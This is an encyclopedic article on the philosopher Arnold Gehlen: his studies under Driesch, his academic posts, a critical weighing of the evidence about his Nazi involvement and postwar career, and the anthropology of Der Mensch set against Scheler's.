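# Arnold Gehlen: His Career, Main Works and Standing

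## Who was Arnold Gehlen, and where did he study and teach?

Arnold Gehlen was a German philosopher and sociologist. Historians of philosophy usually name him, with Max Scheler and Helmuth Plessner, as one of the three founders of modern philosophical anthropology. Philosophers in this German school of thought, which began in the 1920s, compare humans with other living things to understand what a human being is. Gehlen was born in Leipzig on 29 January 1904 and died in Hamburg on 30 January 1976, according to Archivportal-D's *Arnold Gehlen*.

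He owes his place in the school mainly to one book, *Der Mensch* (Man). It has gone through fourteen editions since 1940, according to TU Dresden's *Arnold-Gehlen-Gesamtausgabe*, the project that publishes his collected works. In it he described the human as a "deficient being", an animal with few specialised organs or reliable instincts, which has to survive by acting and building a culture. Sociologists such as Peter Berger, Thomas Luckmann and Niklas Luhmann drew on his work. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and made his career under the regime. Klages and Quaritsch, two professors at the academy where he taught after the war, wrote in *Zur geisteswissenschaftlichen Bedeutung Arnold Gehlens* (1994) that scholars had tended to avoid him for decades, though they mostly agreed that his ideas mattered.

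Philosophical anthropology, the programme Gehlen joined, was ambitious. According to Beller (2010), in *Anthropologie und Ethik bei Arnold Gehlen*, it was meant to avoid metaphysical claims, take in whatever the sciences of nature and culture knew about humans, and organise that material into a connected set of general categories, "from upright gait to morality" in Gehlen's phrase. All three founders assumed that humans have a special position among living things. Scheler called it world-openness, meaning that humans are not tied to one natural environment. Plessner called it excentric positionality, the ability to live from a bodily centre and also stand at a distance from it. Gehlen borrowed a phrase from Nietzsche and called the human the "not yet fixed" animal. The ban on metaphysics fits Gehlen much better than the other two. *Homo defectus w kulturze późnej nowoczesności* (Michalski,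 2013), a Polish monograph on his thought, gives his rejection of their speculative side as the first difference between him and them.

### His posts

Readers need three German academic terms to follow Gehlen's career. The *Habilitation* was a second thesis and examination, after the doctorate, that qualified a scholar to teach at a university and to be considered for a chair. An *Ordinarius*, or full professor, held a permanent chair. A *Vertretung* was a stand-in professorship, in which a scholar carried out the duties of a vacant chair without being appointed to it.

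| Years | Place | Post and subject |
|---|---|---|
| from May 1933 | Frankfurt | Stand-in professor, philosophy |
| winter 1933/34 | Leipzig | Assistant, sociology |
| April 1934 to 1938 | Leipzig | Stand-in professor, from November 1934 full professor, philosophy |
| end of 1938 to 1940 | Königsberg | Full professor, philosophy |
| 1940 to 1944/45 | Vienna | Full professor, philosophy; also head of the psychology institute |
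| May 1947 to 1961/62 | Speyer | Head of the philosophy department, then full professor, sociology and psychology |
| 1962 to 1969 | Aachen | Full professor, sociology |

The starting dates up to 1940 come from Klinger's *Zucht und Leistung* (1997), a critical study of Gehlen under National Socialism. The first two chairs were vacant because the regime had forced out their holders, one of whom was Hans Driesch, Gehlen's doctoral supervisor.

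### Student in Leipzig, and one winter in Cologne

Gehlen studied philosophy at Leipzig, his home town, along with German literature, art history, physics and zoology. He stayed there until 1933, first as a student and then as a young lecturer, except for the winter semester of 1925/26, which he spent in Cologne.

Reference works often list Scheler and Nicolai Hartmann among the people who formed Gehlen as a student, and he could have heard both in Cologne. He went there for Scheler's lectures, but according to Michalski, Scheler was away that winter in Ascona, Switzerland, working on his own anthropology, and the two did not meet. Plessner was lecturing in Scheler's place, so Gehlen probably first came across the third founder of the school by chance. He must have got whatever he owed to Scheler largely from Scheler's books. Hartmann was a professor in Cologne at the time, so Gehlen may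 well have attended his lectures, but Michalski does not mention Hartmann in telling of that winter. There is a firmer link much later, when Hartmann welcomed *Der Mensch* in a 1941 review.

### Driesch and the divided embryos

Driesch (1867–1941), a zoologist turned philosopher, was the one teacher who certainly mattered to Gehlen. According to Kuhn's *Die Metaphysik der Natur im Rahmen der Philosophie von Hans Driesch* (1984), Driesch spent some twenty years on experiments, mostly at the marine station in Naples, before he took the Leipzig chair. He was the best-known defender of vitalism, the view that a non-mechanical factor governs living organisms.

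Driesch's case for it began with sea urchins. A fertilised sea-urchin egg divides into two cells, then four, and in an undisturbed embryo each of the four forms a particular part of the larva, depending on where it lies. When Driesch separated the cells, each one grew into a complete larva, a half or a quarter of the normal size. He also cut embryos in two at a later stage, when they are hollow balls of about a thousand cells, and each half became a whole animal. When he moved cells from a region that would have grown spines to the place of the future mouth, no spines appeared there and the mouth kept its form.

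Driesch concluded that what a cell becomes depends on its relation to the whole. He thought no purely physical and chemical arrangement of different parts could behave like this, since a machine cut in half does not become two smaller machines. He therefore proposed an additional factor, indivisible and non-spatial, that directs growth and repair. He called it *entelechy*, a word from Aristotle, but Aristotle had placed entelechy inside the organism, whereas Driesch's acts on it as if from outside. Later embryologists accepted the experimental results but explained them by signals between cells instead of entelechy.

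In Leipzig he extended the idea to the mind. He thought humans have a form of entelechy, which he called the psychoid. It works unconsciously, learns from experience, and does the actual perceiving and willing, while the conscious self observes and puts the results into words. He accepted that this made consciousness a by-product.

### The thesis of 1927

Gehlen's doctoral thesis, *Zur Theorie der Setzung und des setzungshaften Wissens bei Driesch*, is about Driesch's theory of knowledge and contains little on vitalism. Driesch was one of the examiners. *Setzung* means "positing". For Driesch, positing an object means singling something out in experience, fixing it, and naming it as belonging to some conceptual order. He started from the sentence "I consciously have something" and held that positing can raise any content of consciousness to the level of concepts. Strictly speaking, there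 is no object until this has happened.

Gehlen doubted this last step. He argued that people deal with things before they have concepts for them, and he put three stages where Driesch had two. We first grasp a content as an object but not in concepts, then reflect on the experience, and only then posit the object conceptually. A disturbance sets off the reflection. To use an example that is not Gehlen's own, someone opening a familiar door does not think about the handle until it sticks, and only then looks at it and decides that the lock has jammed. Gehlen drew support from Bergson, who held that perception sketches the body's possible actions, and from Spinoza. His account resembles the views of the American pragmatists, whose work he did not yet know.

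Gehlen also objected that the self that does the positing cannot be the foundation Driesch wanted, because self-awareness itself arises indirectly, through other people and things. He added that which features of a thing go into its concept depends on the changing needs of those who speak the language. His neatest argument starts from Driesch's belief that knowledge comes from a "primal will to order". Gehlen asked how anyone could want order without first having met disorder. If no one could, Driesch's own premise implies that an experience of the unordered comes before all ordering.

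Driesch answered that what looks irrational is only what we have not conceptualised yet. Gehlen thought the irrational was a domain with some order of its own, rather than a gap that thought would eventually fill. His evidence was that we often anticipate regularities we cannot explain, which seems rather weak, since Driesch could count those too as concepts still being formed. Gehlen had promised a positive theory of the irrational, but the thesis ends with little more than a hint that some non-conceptual method might reach it.

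Gehlen rejected his teacher Driesch's use of the solitary "I" as a starting point and his belief that a single logical order can cover everything. He kept the idea that consciousness comes only after a living being has already coped with the world in some other way. In effect, he replaced Driesch's psychoid with acting and feeling. He also kept the habit of drawing closely on biology in his philosophy, which was the more lasting influence.

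### *Wirklicher und unwirklicher Geist*

Accounts differ on whether Gehlen passed the Habilitation in 1930 or 1931. Klinger gives 1931, and Michalski puts the thesis four years after the doctorate. Gehlen's *Wirklicher und unwirklicher Geist* ("Real and Unreal Spirit") was published in Leipzig in 1931, but this does not settle the date, since a thesis could be printed some time after the examination.

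The subtitle describes the work as an investigation "in the method of absolute phenomenology". Edmund Husserl had founded phenomenology to describe experience as it is given, leaving theories aside. Husserl described pure consciousness, but Gehlen wanted to describe a whole situation: a person who feels and acts, that person's body, and the surroundings that act on both. He had hinted at this non-conceptual method in his first thesis, and he allowed himself to use metaphor where concepts were inadequate.

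Gehlen thought that philosophical questions come from experiences in which the world turns strange and we are powerless, such as illness, the prospect of death, or a moral conflict without a solution. Routine usually suppresses the unease, but when it does not, people become melancholy and want to break out of their isolation. Following Fichte, he held that introspection does not help, because people learn who they are by acting. He used the term "real" spirit for thinking that stays in touch with such experience and forms ideas strong enough to guide decisions. Thinking that loses this contact becomes confined to concepts, and Gehlen believed that modern science and specialisation were making this the normal condition. He complained that young people were growing old in spirit and that adults were becoming childish.

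The book already outlines most of Gehlen's later thought. He holds that human life is in constant danger and needs an external form to steady it, and that a person becomes fully capable of action by accepting an order larger than himself and giving up selfish interests for it. In 1931 he called the steadying structures "situations" and "stages of being"; he later called them institutions. The book is poorly argued. Michalski, a sympathetic reader, finds declarations where there should be reasons, and a style close to poetic prose. Few people took notice of the book, and Gehlen soon distanced himself from its theses, though he continued to say that his theory of action had started there.

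### Fichte, Hegel and the Leipzig circle

Disappointed with these experiments, he turned to German idealism, above all to Fichte and Hegel. The main result was *Theorie der Willensfreiheit* (Theory of Free Will, 1933). Its chapters, as reprinted in Gehlen (1966), *Theorie der Willensfreiheit und frühe philosophische Schriften*, begin with freedom in the organism and among the drives, move through imagination and character to "reflection on reflection" and freedom under the law, and end with giving up freedom voluntarily. The title of the last chapter returns to the theme of self-sacrifice in his habilitation thesis.

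In an early essay in the same volume, Gehlen explains "reflection on reflection" by arguing against the existential philosophers. Kierkegaard had objected to Hegel that thought cannot reach existing. Karl Jaspers, in Gehlen's account, used reflection in the same spirit, to dissolve every fixed picture of the world. Gehlen replied that this kind of reflection is naive about itself. A man doubts the reality of the outer world for an hour, then goes back to acting in it, and the two states alternate without any connection. He has left out the relation between his doubting and himself as the doubter. Idealism begins when that relation becomes the object of a second reflection.

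The second reflection finds laws, such as the rule that a general judgement leads thought to its opposite. When someone asserts that all human actions are strictly determined, for example, the thought that there may be freedom after all arises at once. To reach this second level, a person has to break away from his immediate interests and drives. Gehlen held that this break is both an act and a thought, the one point where thinking and being coincide, and therefore the answer to Kierkegaard. He also took from Schelling the idea that some questions have no theoretical solution and that we outlive them by acting. He wrote less about Heidegger, whose descriptions he thought were finely observed but were art and did not found an ontology.

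Nielsen (2023), in *Tendenz auf mehr Leben*, writes that Gehlen came "originally" from Hegel. The two theses indicate that this dates Hegel's influence some years too early, though it is right about Gehlen's position in 1933. Gehlen did not entirely abandon idealism when he became an anthropologist. Michalski follows an older study by Lothar Samson, which traced the influence of Fichte and Hegel in Gehlen's mature work.

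At Leipzig, besides Driesch's circle, Gehlen belonged to a group around Hans Freyer, a philosopher and sociologist at the university. Later writers call this group the Leipzig School. It also included Gunther Ipsen, Karl Heinz Pfeffer and Helmut Schelsky, and many of its members were active Nazis. Gehlen was Freyer's assistant at the Sociological Institute in the winter of 1933/34. According to Michalski, the two shared a conviction that impulses come to nothing without form, and that only form can save them. Georg Simmel and the young György Lukács, by contrast, had seen a tragedy in culture because its fixed forms stifle the living impulses that produced them. Gehlen's connection with Freyer also helps explain how he could later hold two chairs in sociology despite being trained in philosophy.

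### Speyer and Aachen

After the war Gehlen lost his university post and went to work at a new academy for administrators in Speyer, in the French zone of occupation. Pappé (1967), in *Gehlen, Arnold (1904–1976)*, dates his professorship there to 1948, but the academy's own publications give an earlier date. *Arnold Gehlen zum Gedächtnis*, its memorial volume (König, Ryffel and Klages, 1976), says he started in May 1947, and Klages and Quaritsch also give 1947. Pappé may have meant the chair of sociology and psychology, which Gehlen took only after heading the philosophy department for a time.

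The academy's beginnings were makeshift. Letters between Gehlen and the academy took ten days or more, and he could not visit its president because he was unable to get a pass from the American zone into the French. The military government had modelled the academy's rules on those of the École Nationale d'Administration in Paris. The founders wanted officials who were broadly educated as well as competent, so the academy taught philosophy, history, psychology and languages alongside law and economics.

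In a letter of 1947, Gehlen said he would teach such people that the deepest human need is for permanence and security, and that every social order depends on it. He would also teach that humans endanger their own social orders because they push things too far and are so easy to mould, seduce and corrupt. He would draw these lessons from concrete cases and wanted no "rigid catechism" or dogmatic ideology, whether materialist or spiritual, though his objection to dogmatic ideology sounds odd given his record.

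According to Klages and Quaritsch, Gehlen taught a wide range of subjects at Speyer, although his students were mostly trainee lawyers who came for three months and he could have repeated one standard course for years. He lectured on German social and cultural history, Descartes, Machiavelli, Freyer, the economist Joseph Schumpeter, revolution, capitalism and technology. He also gave seminars on bureaucracy and constitutional policy, and practical classes on personality research and aptitude testing. In the seminars he did all the talking and asked only for attention. Klages and Quaritsch reckon that he covered the work of half a dozen chairs and that nobody who heard him forgot it. They are praising a former colleague, but the list of courses supports the first claim. Gehlen was rector for two academic years, 1951/52 and 1952/53, and wrote most of his postwar books in Speyer.

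Accounts differ on whether Gehlen moved into sociology by choice. Plas and Raulet, writing on the history of philosophical anthropology, hold that he and Plessner both deliberately took chairs in sociology rather than philosophy after the war. Klages and Quaritsch write that the times had driven Gehlen to provincial Speyer. Both may be true, since he began there as a philosopher, out of need, and changed subject once he was settled.

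His last post was the chair of sociology at the technical university in Aachen, where he taught until he retired in 1969. He most likely started there in the spring of 1962, though he may have been appointed the year before. Klages and Quaritsch date the end of his time at Speyer to 1961, and Pappé places him in Aachen after 1962. According to the memorial volume, he spent thirty semesters at Speyer, which, counted from the summer of 1947, end with the winter semester of 1961/62.

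## How closely was Gehlen tied to National Socialism, and what did it do to his career?

Gehlen was a junior lecturer in Leipzig when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the day after Gehlen's 29th birthday. At 30 he held a full chair there, and before he was 36 he had moved to a second in Königsberg and been offered a third in Vienna. Academics rarely rise that fast in ordinary times. Scholars still disagree about how much of a Nazi he was, partly because some of the evidence is weaker than it looks.

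### Party and university offices

Gehlen joined the NSDAP, the Nazi party, on 1 May 1933, as Martin Heidegger and the jurist Carl Schmitt did. Leaman (1991), in *Contextual Misreadings*, used party and ministry files to trace the careers of all 214 philosophers who taught under the Nazis at universities within Germany's 1937 borders. His entry on Gehlen gives the membership number 2,432,245. Gehlen was a cell leader, a minor local official, in the party branch of Böhlitz-Ehrenberg near Leipzig until 1935. He joined the Nazi teachers' league in August 1933 and also belonged to the league for university lecturers.

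Gehlen headed the lecturers' organisation at Leipzig for two semesters. In that post he had to assess the politics of people the university wanted to appoint. *Abenteuer der Moderne* (Wagner 2025), a history of postwar West German sociology, ranks the office second only to the rector's. In 1936 Gehlen taught courses for party functionaries, and until 1940 he reviewed new philosophy books for the office of Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologue. In April 1942 he became executive director of the German Philosophical Society.

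Party membership is weak evidence of conviction, because it also helped people's careers. Gehlen's office in Leipzig is stronger evidence, because it let him influence other people's careers on political grounds.

He also signed a public vow of allegiance, though accounts differ on which one. Klinger dates it to November 1933, when professors declared their support for Hitler and the Nazi state. Wagner says Gehlen signed before the Reichstag election of 5 March 1933, but has probably confused the November declaration with an appeal that some 300 academics signed that March. Leaman mentions the March appeal in his entry on the philosopher Hugo Dingler, but records only the November declaration for Gehlen. The November signature is weak evidence of commitment to National Socialism, since Hans-Georg Gadamer also signed and Leaman lists no party membership for him.

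### How the posts fell vacant

Gehlen owed his first post directly to a civil service law of 7 April 1933 that allowed the regime to remove Jewish, pacifist and left-wing teachers. Paul Tillich, a philosopher and religious socialist in Frankfurt, belonged to the Social Democratic Party and edited a socialist journal. As dean, he had sided with Jewish and left-wing students after Nazi stormtroopers attacked them in July 1932. The authorities suspended him in April 1933, and on 6 May the Prussian ministry made Gehlen his stand-in. Tillich emigrated to the United States that autumn.

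By winter Gehlen was back in Leipzig as assistant to Hans Freyer, who had just taken over an institute in much the same way. Its acting director, the historian Walter Goetz, had sat in parliament for a liberal party and had to leave after the April law. Hoyer (1991) describes in *Das politische Semester* how Freyer promoted himself for the post with a pamphlet proposing a compulsory first semester of political education. The Nazi press praised it, and Freyer became director on 1 October 1933.

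Gehlen next took over Driesch's chair, rising from stand-in to full professor during 1934. Leaman's entry gives political reasons for Driesch's removal in 1933 and describes him as "not Jewish", so Klinger is almost certainly mistaken in writing that the regime dismissed him as a Jew. Rosenberg's staff regarded Driesch as "an exponent of the Weimar system", and in 1935 the authorities banned him from lecturing in public. Oppenheimer, in *Driesch, Hans Adolf Eduard*, also attributes his early retirement to his lack of sympathy with the regime.

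Wagner gives two reasons for Driesch's removal, pacifism and Jewish origin, but only pacifism fits Leaman's files. It was probably not the only reason, because Driesch had also defended Jewish colleagues. When antisemitic students in Hanover campaigned against Theodor Lessing, a Jewish professor and socialist, in the mid-1920s, Driesch wrote in a Berlin newspaper that they were looking for a pretext to remove a republican and a Jew. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported the article at the time. Episodes like this may explain Klinger's error. Correcting it does little to excuse Gehlen, who still took his teacher's chair after the regime had forced Driesch out for his opinions.

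Theodor Litt, another Leipzig philosopher, left at his own request. According to Klinger, Gehlen took over Litt's chair in 1937 and became acting director of Litt's institute a year later.

In Königsberg, Gehlen succeeded Hans Heyse, who had left for Göttingen, in the chair associated with Kant. Klinger dates the move to the end of 1938 and Leaman to March. Leaman also says Gadamer arrived in Leipzig that March to stand in for Gehlen, so the earlier date may mark the start of a temporary arrangement. The minister of education, Bernhard Rust, wanted a line of eastern universities to serve as a wall of the "German spirit" against communism. Gadamer later recalled that the ministry had offered Gehlen great prospects for building up the university, and thought this had surely helped to persuade Gehlen.

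Klinger also credits Gehlen with bringing Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian student of animal behaviour, to Königsberg. Gehlen may have favoured the appointment, but there is no good evidence that he secured it. The dates count against it, because the ministry called Gehlen to Vienna on 3 January 1940 and appointed Lorenz, over the faculty's objections, only from 1 September. Gehlen could have started the process before he left, and he would have had an interest in it because Lorenz's new institute became a section of the philosophical institute. But Klinger's argument rests mainly on the influence that the circle of Gehlen's friend Gunther Ipsen had at the ministry, and the ministry sent Ipsen to Vienna at the same time as Gehlen.

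Gehlen's post in Vienna became vacant as part of a much larger purge. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, the new rulers removed 97 of the 267 teachers in the university's philosophical faculty, according to a count Klinger cites. They dismissed Robert Reininger in May 1939, and Gehlen took his chair. The ministry told Gehlen and Ipsen to reorganise the philosophical institutes. Wagner quotes a conjecture that the aim was to prepare research for German expansion into south-eastern Europe. The plans had hardly got started when the army called both men up as psychologists.

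From October 1941 to May 1942 Gehlen wrote assessments for the army's psychological testing station in Prague, then transferred to a similar office in Vienna. Klinger thinks Gehlen was putting his anthropology into practice. Klinger's one good piece of evidence is a letter from the philosopher Josef Pieper, who served with the army psychologists in Münster. In the spring of 1942 Pieper had to give a talk on *Der Mensch* when superiors came from Berlin to inspect his office. This shows that army psychologists were reading the book, but not that Gehlen cared much for their work. According to Wagner, Gehlen kept asking for leave and for books so that he could get on with his own work.

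Gehlen does not seem to have expected Germany to win the war. In December 1942 he wrote to Carl Schmitt predicting a "Kleistian end" for the Reich, after the poet Heinrich von Kleist, who killed himself. Yet he fought on as an officer in Silesia, where he was badly wounded. In the early 1960s he told colleagues in a pub that in Silesia he had threatened to shoot a sergeant who wanted to desert, and that he would have done it.

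### *Der Staat und die Philosophie*

In his Leipzig inaugural lecture, *Der Staat und die Philosophie* (The State and Philosophy), published in 1935, Gehlen declared the state to be the "necessary and natural object" of the mind, and therefore of philosophy. Klinger takes him to mean the Nazi state as it existed at the time. If so, his position left philosophers no obvious standpoint from which to reject that state.

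Freyer had called for a "philosophy for statesmen" two years earlier, so the lecture suited the Leipzig circle. It also took up the theme of self-sacrifice from Gehlen's earlier books, putting a particular state in place of the larger order he had wanted people to accept. The lecture is therefore hard to dismiss as flattery unconnected to his beliefs.

His journalism was cruder, as examples collected by Wagner show. In 1934 Gehlen wrote that only members of the same race can share "vital" values, and only members of the same people can share political ones. In the party newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, he complained that Hegel had not grasped the reality of the *völkisch*, the ethnic idea of the nation. Elsewhere he quoted a sentence from *Mein Kampf* about the purest idealism coinciding with the deepest knowledge, and called it perfectly true. In 1935 he announced a "philosophy of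 National Socialism" but wrote only a fragment of it.

After the war Gehlen republished many of his older writings unchanged, but not this lecture. It came back into print in his collected works in 1980, after his death.

### Was he a "Nazi philosopher"?

Klinger presents Gehlen as the rising star of German philosophy during its turn to fascism. Besides Gehlen's appointments and offices, Klinger's main evidence is a secret 1938 report by the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. In it, the SD described Gehlen as an effective factor in the "political activation of philosophy".

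According to Leaman and Simon's *SD über Philosophie-Professoren*, the SD recruited informants among academics and told its report writers to be accurate and thorough and to avoid propaganda. The 1938 verdict on Gehlen is therefore better evidence than public praise would be, since nobody wrote it to please him or to impress readers. It shows that the SD found him useful, but not what he believed or whether his philosophy was a Nazi one.

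Leaman and Simon also published an SD survey of philosophy professors from about 1942. The compilers counted 13 as bound to a church, 12 as liberal and 25 as indifferent, among them Gadamer and Nicolai Hartmann. They listed Heidegger as "politically positive" and had a further group for philosophers trying to build a National Socialist philosophy. Gehlen appears on their staff list for Vienna, but not among the church-bound, liberal or indifferent professors. The compilers must therefore have thought well of his politics, unless they forgot him, which is possible in such a careless typescript.

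Rehberg (2021) makes the case on the other side in *Theodor W. Adorno und Arnold Gehlen*. He worked at Gehlen's institute in Aachen and edits the collected works, so he is unusually well informed but not neutral. According to files he cites from the Leipzig university archive, the Nazi government of Saxony, in Dresden, did not want Gehlen for Driesch's chair and at most tolerated him because the university insisted. Rehberg calls the inaugural lecture terrible, though he suggests that Gehlen may have written it with Dresden's distrust in mind. He also grants that Gehlen was a nationalist, obsessed with order and close to what the new government promised. But he thinks that Gehlen scattered Nazi terms through *Der Mensch* out of opportunism, and that none of this made him a "Nazi philosopher".

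Wagner agrees with Rehberg about the appointment and adds that the politicians in Dresden found Gehlen too bourgeois. So the party did not simply impose him on Leipzig, but this does not show that the choice was non-political. The same government had rejected the faculty's candidate for Goetz's chair in April 1933, on vague political grounds, and could have rejected Gehlen too if it had strongly objected. The university that insisted on him had already lost Driesch and Goetz, and his patron, Freyer, had just served as dean of the faculty.

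Rehberg's point also concerns only one of several appointments. Whatever officials in Dresden thought in 1934, the ministry in Berlin later gave Gehlen the chair in Vienna and trusted him to reorganise philosophy there.

Gehlen had Nazi critics. Ernst Krieck, a party ideologue, complained that his anthropology did not rest on race, and the philosopher Gerhard Lehmann found too little in it about the national community. Defenders of other philosophers have used similar attacks to distance them from Nazism. Leaman argued in Heidegger's case that the party never settled on one official philosophy and that rival versions of National Socialism competed throughout the period. The same argument applies to Gehlen. Supporters of biological racism also attacked Schmitt and the philosopher Erich Rothacker, both of whom worked for the regime. Krieck's criticism therefore shows only that Gehlen did not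 share Krieck's version of National Socialism.

One account suggests that Gehlen was not merely an opportunist. Wolfgang Harich, an East German philosopher and committed communist, reported that Gehlen told him in 1952 about a visit from French officers in a military hospital just after the war. They offered to restart his career once he had gone through denazification, the Allied procedure for examining former Nazis. Gehlen refused, telling them that one had either been a Nazi or not, and that he had been one and stood by it. The story is second-hand and makes Gehlen look brave, and two years after the war he did take a post that the French had created. Still, he had nothing to gain by telling this to a communist.

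On the public record, Gehlen actively supported the regime for at least its first seven years and was among those in his field who benefited most from it. Rehberg's evidence shows that his career began less smoothly than Klinger describes, but it does not change this conclusion. Whether his philosophy was itself National Socialist is a separate question that depends mostly on *Der Mensch*, whose first edition (1940) contained passages that Gehlen later revised.

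### Dismissal and a second career

Gehlen lost the Vienna chair in 1945. According to Rehberg, an order that year removed all professors who came from Germany proper, so his dismissal did not depend on his record. Wagner reports that the occupation authorities later classified him as a *Mitläufer*, or follower, the second mildest of the five grades used in denazification. This was generous, since he had vetted appointments for the party. Klinger mentions that the Austrian Academy of Sciences nevertheless elected him a corresponding member, but does not give the date.

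Gehlen was teaching again by May 1947, in Speyer, but some of his colleagues did better. The jurist Ernst Forsthoff had joined the stormtroopers in 1933 and published *Der totale Staat* (The Total State) the same year. The Americans removed him from his Heidelberg chair in 1945, but he had it back by 1949. Gehlen never again held a chair at one of the old universities. Klinger describes Speyer as banishment to the academic provinces. Gehlen seems to have felt much the same; according to Rehberg, he thought Heidelberg and Bonn had unjustly passed him over.

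The Heidelberg affair is the best documented of these defeats. In 1958 Gehlen had a real chance of a chair in sociology at Heidelberg. His strongest supporter was Karl Löwith, a philosopher who had returned from exile. Theodor W. Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who had returned from American exile to run the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, opposed him. Adorno wrote a report, dated 23 April 1958, which Horkheimer sent to Heidelberg. Adorno began by writing that they had hardly imagined how bad Gehlen was. He accused Gehlen of assembling all the instruments of fascism and removing only the ethnic ideology. The Nazis had claimed that a master race was worth more than others, Adorno argued, whereas Gehlen fanatically justified domination for its own sake.

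Klinger gives a different account, taken from the historian Jerry Muller, in which the sociologist René König, another returned emigrant, blocked the appointment by showing the faculty the Nazi passages in the 1940 edition of *Der Mensch*. The two accounts are compatible, and König's evidence would have supported Adorno and Horkheimer's argument. The Frankfurt report survives in Horkheimer's papers, whereas König's part rests on Muller's account. It is unclear whether the report or König's intervention decided the matter, if either did. The extent of Adorno's hostility is also unclear, since a few years later he was inviting Gehlen to debate with him on the radio.

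Forsthoff's return makes it unlikely that a Nazi past alone was enough to keep a man out of Heidelberg. Gehlen probably had difficulty because he now wanted a chair in sociology, where returned emigrants had influence and were willing to use it against him. By Klinger's account, his appointment in Aachen a few years later still went through smoothly.

Helmut Schelsky, Gehlen's former pupil and by then one of the most successful sociologists in West Germany, later tried to get him an honorary doctorate in Münster, but student protests ended the plan. Public bodies and employers were more willing to work with him. During the 1950s Gehlen worked for the higher administrative court of Rhineland-Palatinate and spoke at training events for the army, the police and the interior ministry. He also advised a foundation of the employers' federation.

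In a speech for Gehlen's 70th birthday in 1974, Forsthoff claimed that Gehlen had not even pretended to support the race theories current in 1940, and that this proved he had never thought of his career. Gehlen's 1934 article on race and shared values is enough to refute the general claim.

His past left him without a post for about two years and kept him from getting a chair at a major university and an honorary degree. These losses mattered to someone of his ambition and help explain why he felt isolated in the Federal Republic. They were small compared with what happened to the men whose places he took. Tillich had to start again in another country at 47, and Driesch died in 1941 without getting his chair back.

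## What did Der Mensch argue, and how does it differ from Scheler and Plessner?

The first edition of Gehlen's *Der Mensch* appeared in Berlin in 1940 and ran to 471 pages, with most of the openly political passages near the end. Perception, movement and language take up about half of the 1955 edition.

Gehlen began with the pictures people have of themselves. Someone who thinks he is a child of God will behave differently from someone who thinks he is a successful ape. Gehlen asked why any living thing should need such a picture, rather than defending either one. He answered that humans have to make something of themselves to live, and cannot do so without some idea of what to become. According to Klinger, who quotes the 1940 text at length, Gehlen was looking for a single structural law behind every human peculiarity, physical or mental, so that he would not have to start by dividing people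 into body and soul.

### Missing organs and surplus impulses

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had argued that each animal species lives in its own environment, made up of the few things its senses pick out and its body can deal with. In his best-known example, a tick waits on a twig until it smells a mammal, and hardly anything else matters to it. Gehlen applied this idea to humans and found that they fit no environment. They have no coat against the weather, no natural weapons and few instincts to guide their behavior, and they are too slow to escape most predators.

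Gehlen based his anatomical argument on the work of Louis Bolk, a Dutch anatomist who held that adult humans keep features that other primates have only before birth. Apes pass through this stage in the womb and then specialise, whereas humans stay in it. Gehlen concluded, in a remark that Nielsen quotes, that "put very crudely" the ape descends from the human. He meant that a specialised form can develop from an unspecialised one, but not the reverse. In later editions he added an idea from the Swiss zoologist Adolf Portmann, who called human birth a normal premature birth because newborns are helpless compared with the young of other higher mammals. Portmann published this only after 1940, so the original argument did not depend on it.

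Instinct does not filter the world for humans, so they take in far more than they can use. Gehlen, like Scheler, called this world-openness, but he stressed the burden it imposes. He also thought human impulses are excessive. People have much more energy than their immediate needs use up, and sexual desire, his main example, is no longer tied to the rhythms of nature and never quite goes away. Humans need this surplus because they are poorly equipped and have to provide for tomorrow as well as today, but it is only a constant pressure until they give it some order.

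Gehlen argued that humans can survive only by acting, by which he meant changing what they find until they can live with it. People make clothes, tools and rules, which together form a culture. Having hands with no fixed task seems like a defect, but it helps people survive because such hands can learn almost any task. Still, nobody could live for long if every act took as much effort as the first. Habits, language and self-control save people this effort, an effect Gehlen called "relief".

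### A child and a ball

A baby learning to handle a ball goes through all these steps. At first it waves its arms aimlessly, and one hand happens to hit the ball. The bump interrupts the movement, and the baby feels its own arm and the ball in the same experience. It tries again. Gehlen thought babies do this because they enjoy their own activity, a point Nielsen emphasises. The child meets the world as a series of surprises long before it looks for useful things in it. So although Gehlen started from survival, he did not think every human activity directly serves it.

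After many repetitions, sight, touch and movement work together. Sight now guides the hand, and the child can see at a glance that the ball is smooth and light. Gehlen credited this to the imagination, which fills in what the hand would feel. The hand no longer has to test everything and is free for other work. Gehlen also claimed that nothing in human life is simply unconscious, and that some things have only become so. This is plainly false of digestion, but it describes grasping and walking well.

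Then the child learns to say "ball". Until then, recognising the ball meant reaching for it, but now the child can respond with a word, which takes much less effort. Gehlen found nearly the same idea in A. A. Grünbaum of Utrecht, who had observed that speech gradually replaces the bursts of whole-body movement with which small children discharge excitement. Speaking leaves things as they are, so the child can talk about the ball and put off doing anything with it. Gehlen thought this feature of speech made all theory possible.

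A child needs self-control to wait when another child has the ball. Gehlen called the gap between an impulse and the action a *hiatus*. Only another impulse can hold an impulse back, and the surplus energy supplies it. The child then becomes conscious of what it wants, and can wait or want something else. Adults insist on such restraint at first, and with practice it becomes character, a stock of attitudes and principles that a person no longer has to decide on each time. Gehlen thought people should not keep questioning these basic decisions, which is sensible advice for most habits but more doubtful for moral and political convictions.

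### What separates humans from animals?

Scheler had given his answer in 1928 in *Die Stellung des Menschen im Kosmos* (The Human Place in the Cosmos), a short book that began as a lecture. He arranged living things in levels, from the blind urge of plants upwards, and held that only humans have what he called spirit. Spirit enables a person to say no to his drives, and therefore to see things as objects and not only as something to eat or avoid. It has no energy of its own but directs the energy of the drives, as a sluice gate directs water.

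Scheler wrote that a dog may live in a garden for years and visit every corner of it, but never form a picture of the whole garden that does not depend on where it is standing. He explained that the dog cannot treat its own body as an object, and so cannot allow for its own position. Gehlen quoted this passage and called it very true, but he rejected Scheler's next claim, that the centre from which we turn the world into objects cannot itself be part of the world.

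Gehlen objected that consciousness cannot be separated from what supports it: an upright body, senses that check and relieve one another, and movements that we feel as we make them. Things are objects for us because we can act on them. He also argued against Descartes, who had found certainty in the fact that he was thinking. Gehlen pointed out that thinking about thinking is still thinking, but thinking about willing is not willing, because really willing something involves a decision. He therefore believed that philosophers who start from consciousness easily mistake an imagined world for the real one.

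Gehlen devoted a chapter of *Der Mensch* to rejecting the scheme of levels, which treats humans as animals with spirit added. That scheme implies that human bodies and drives are still those of animals. Gehlen thought that humans differ from animals at every level, including in how a baby moves its arms.

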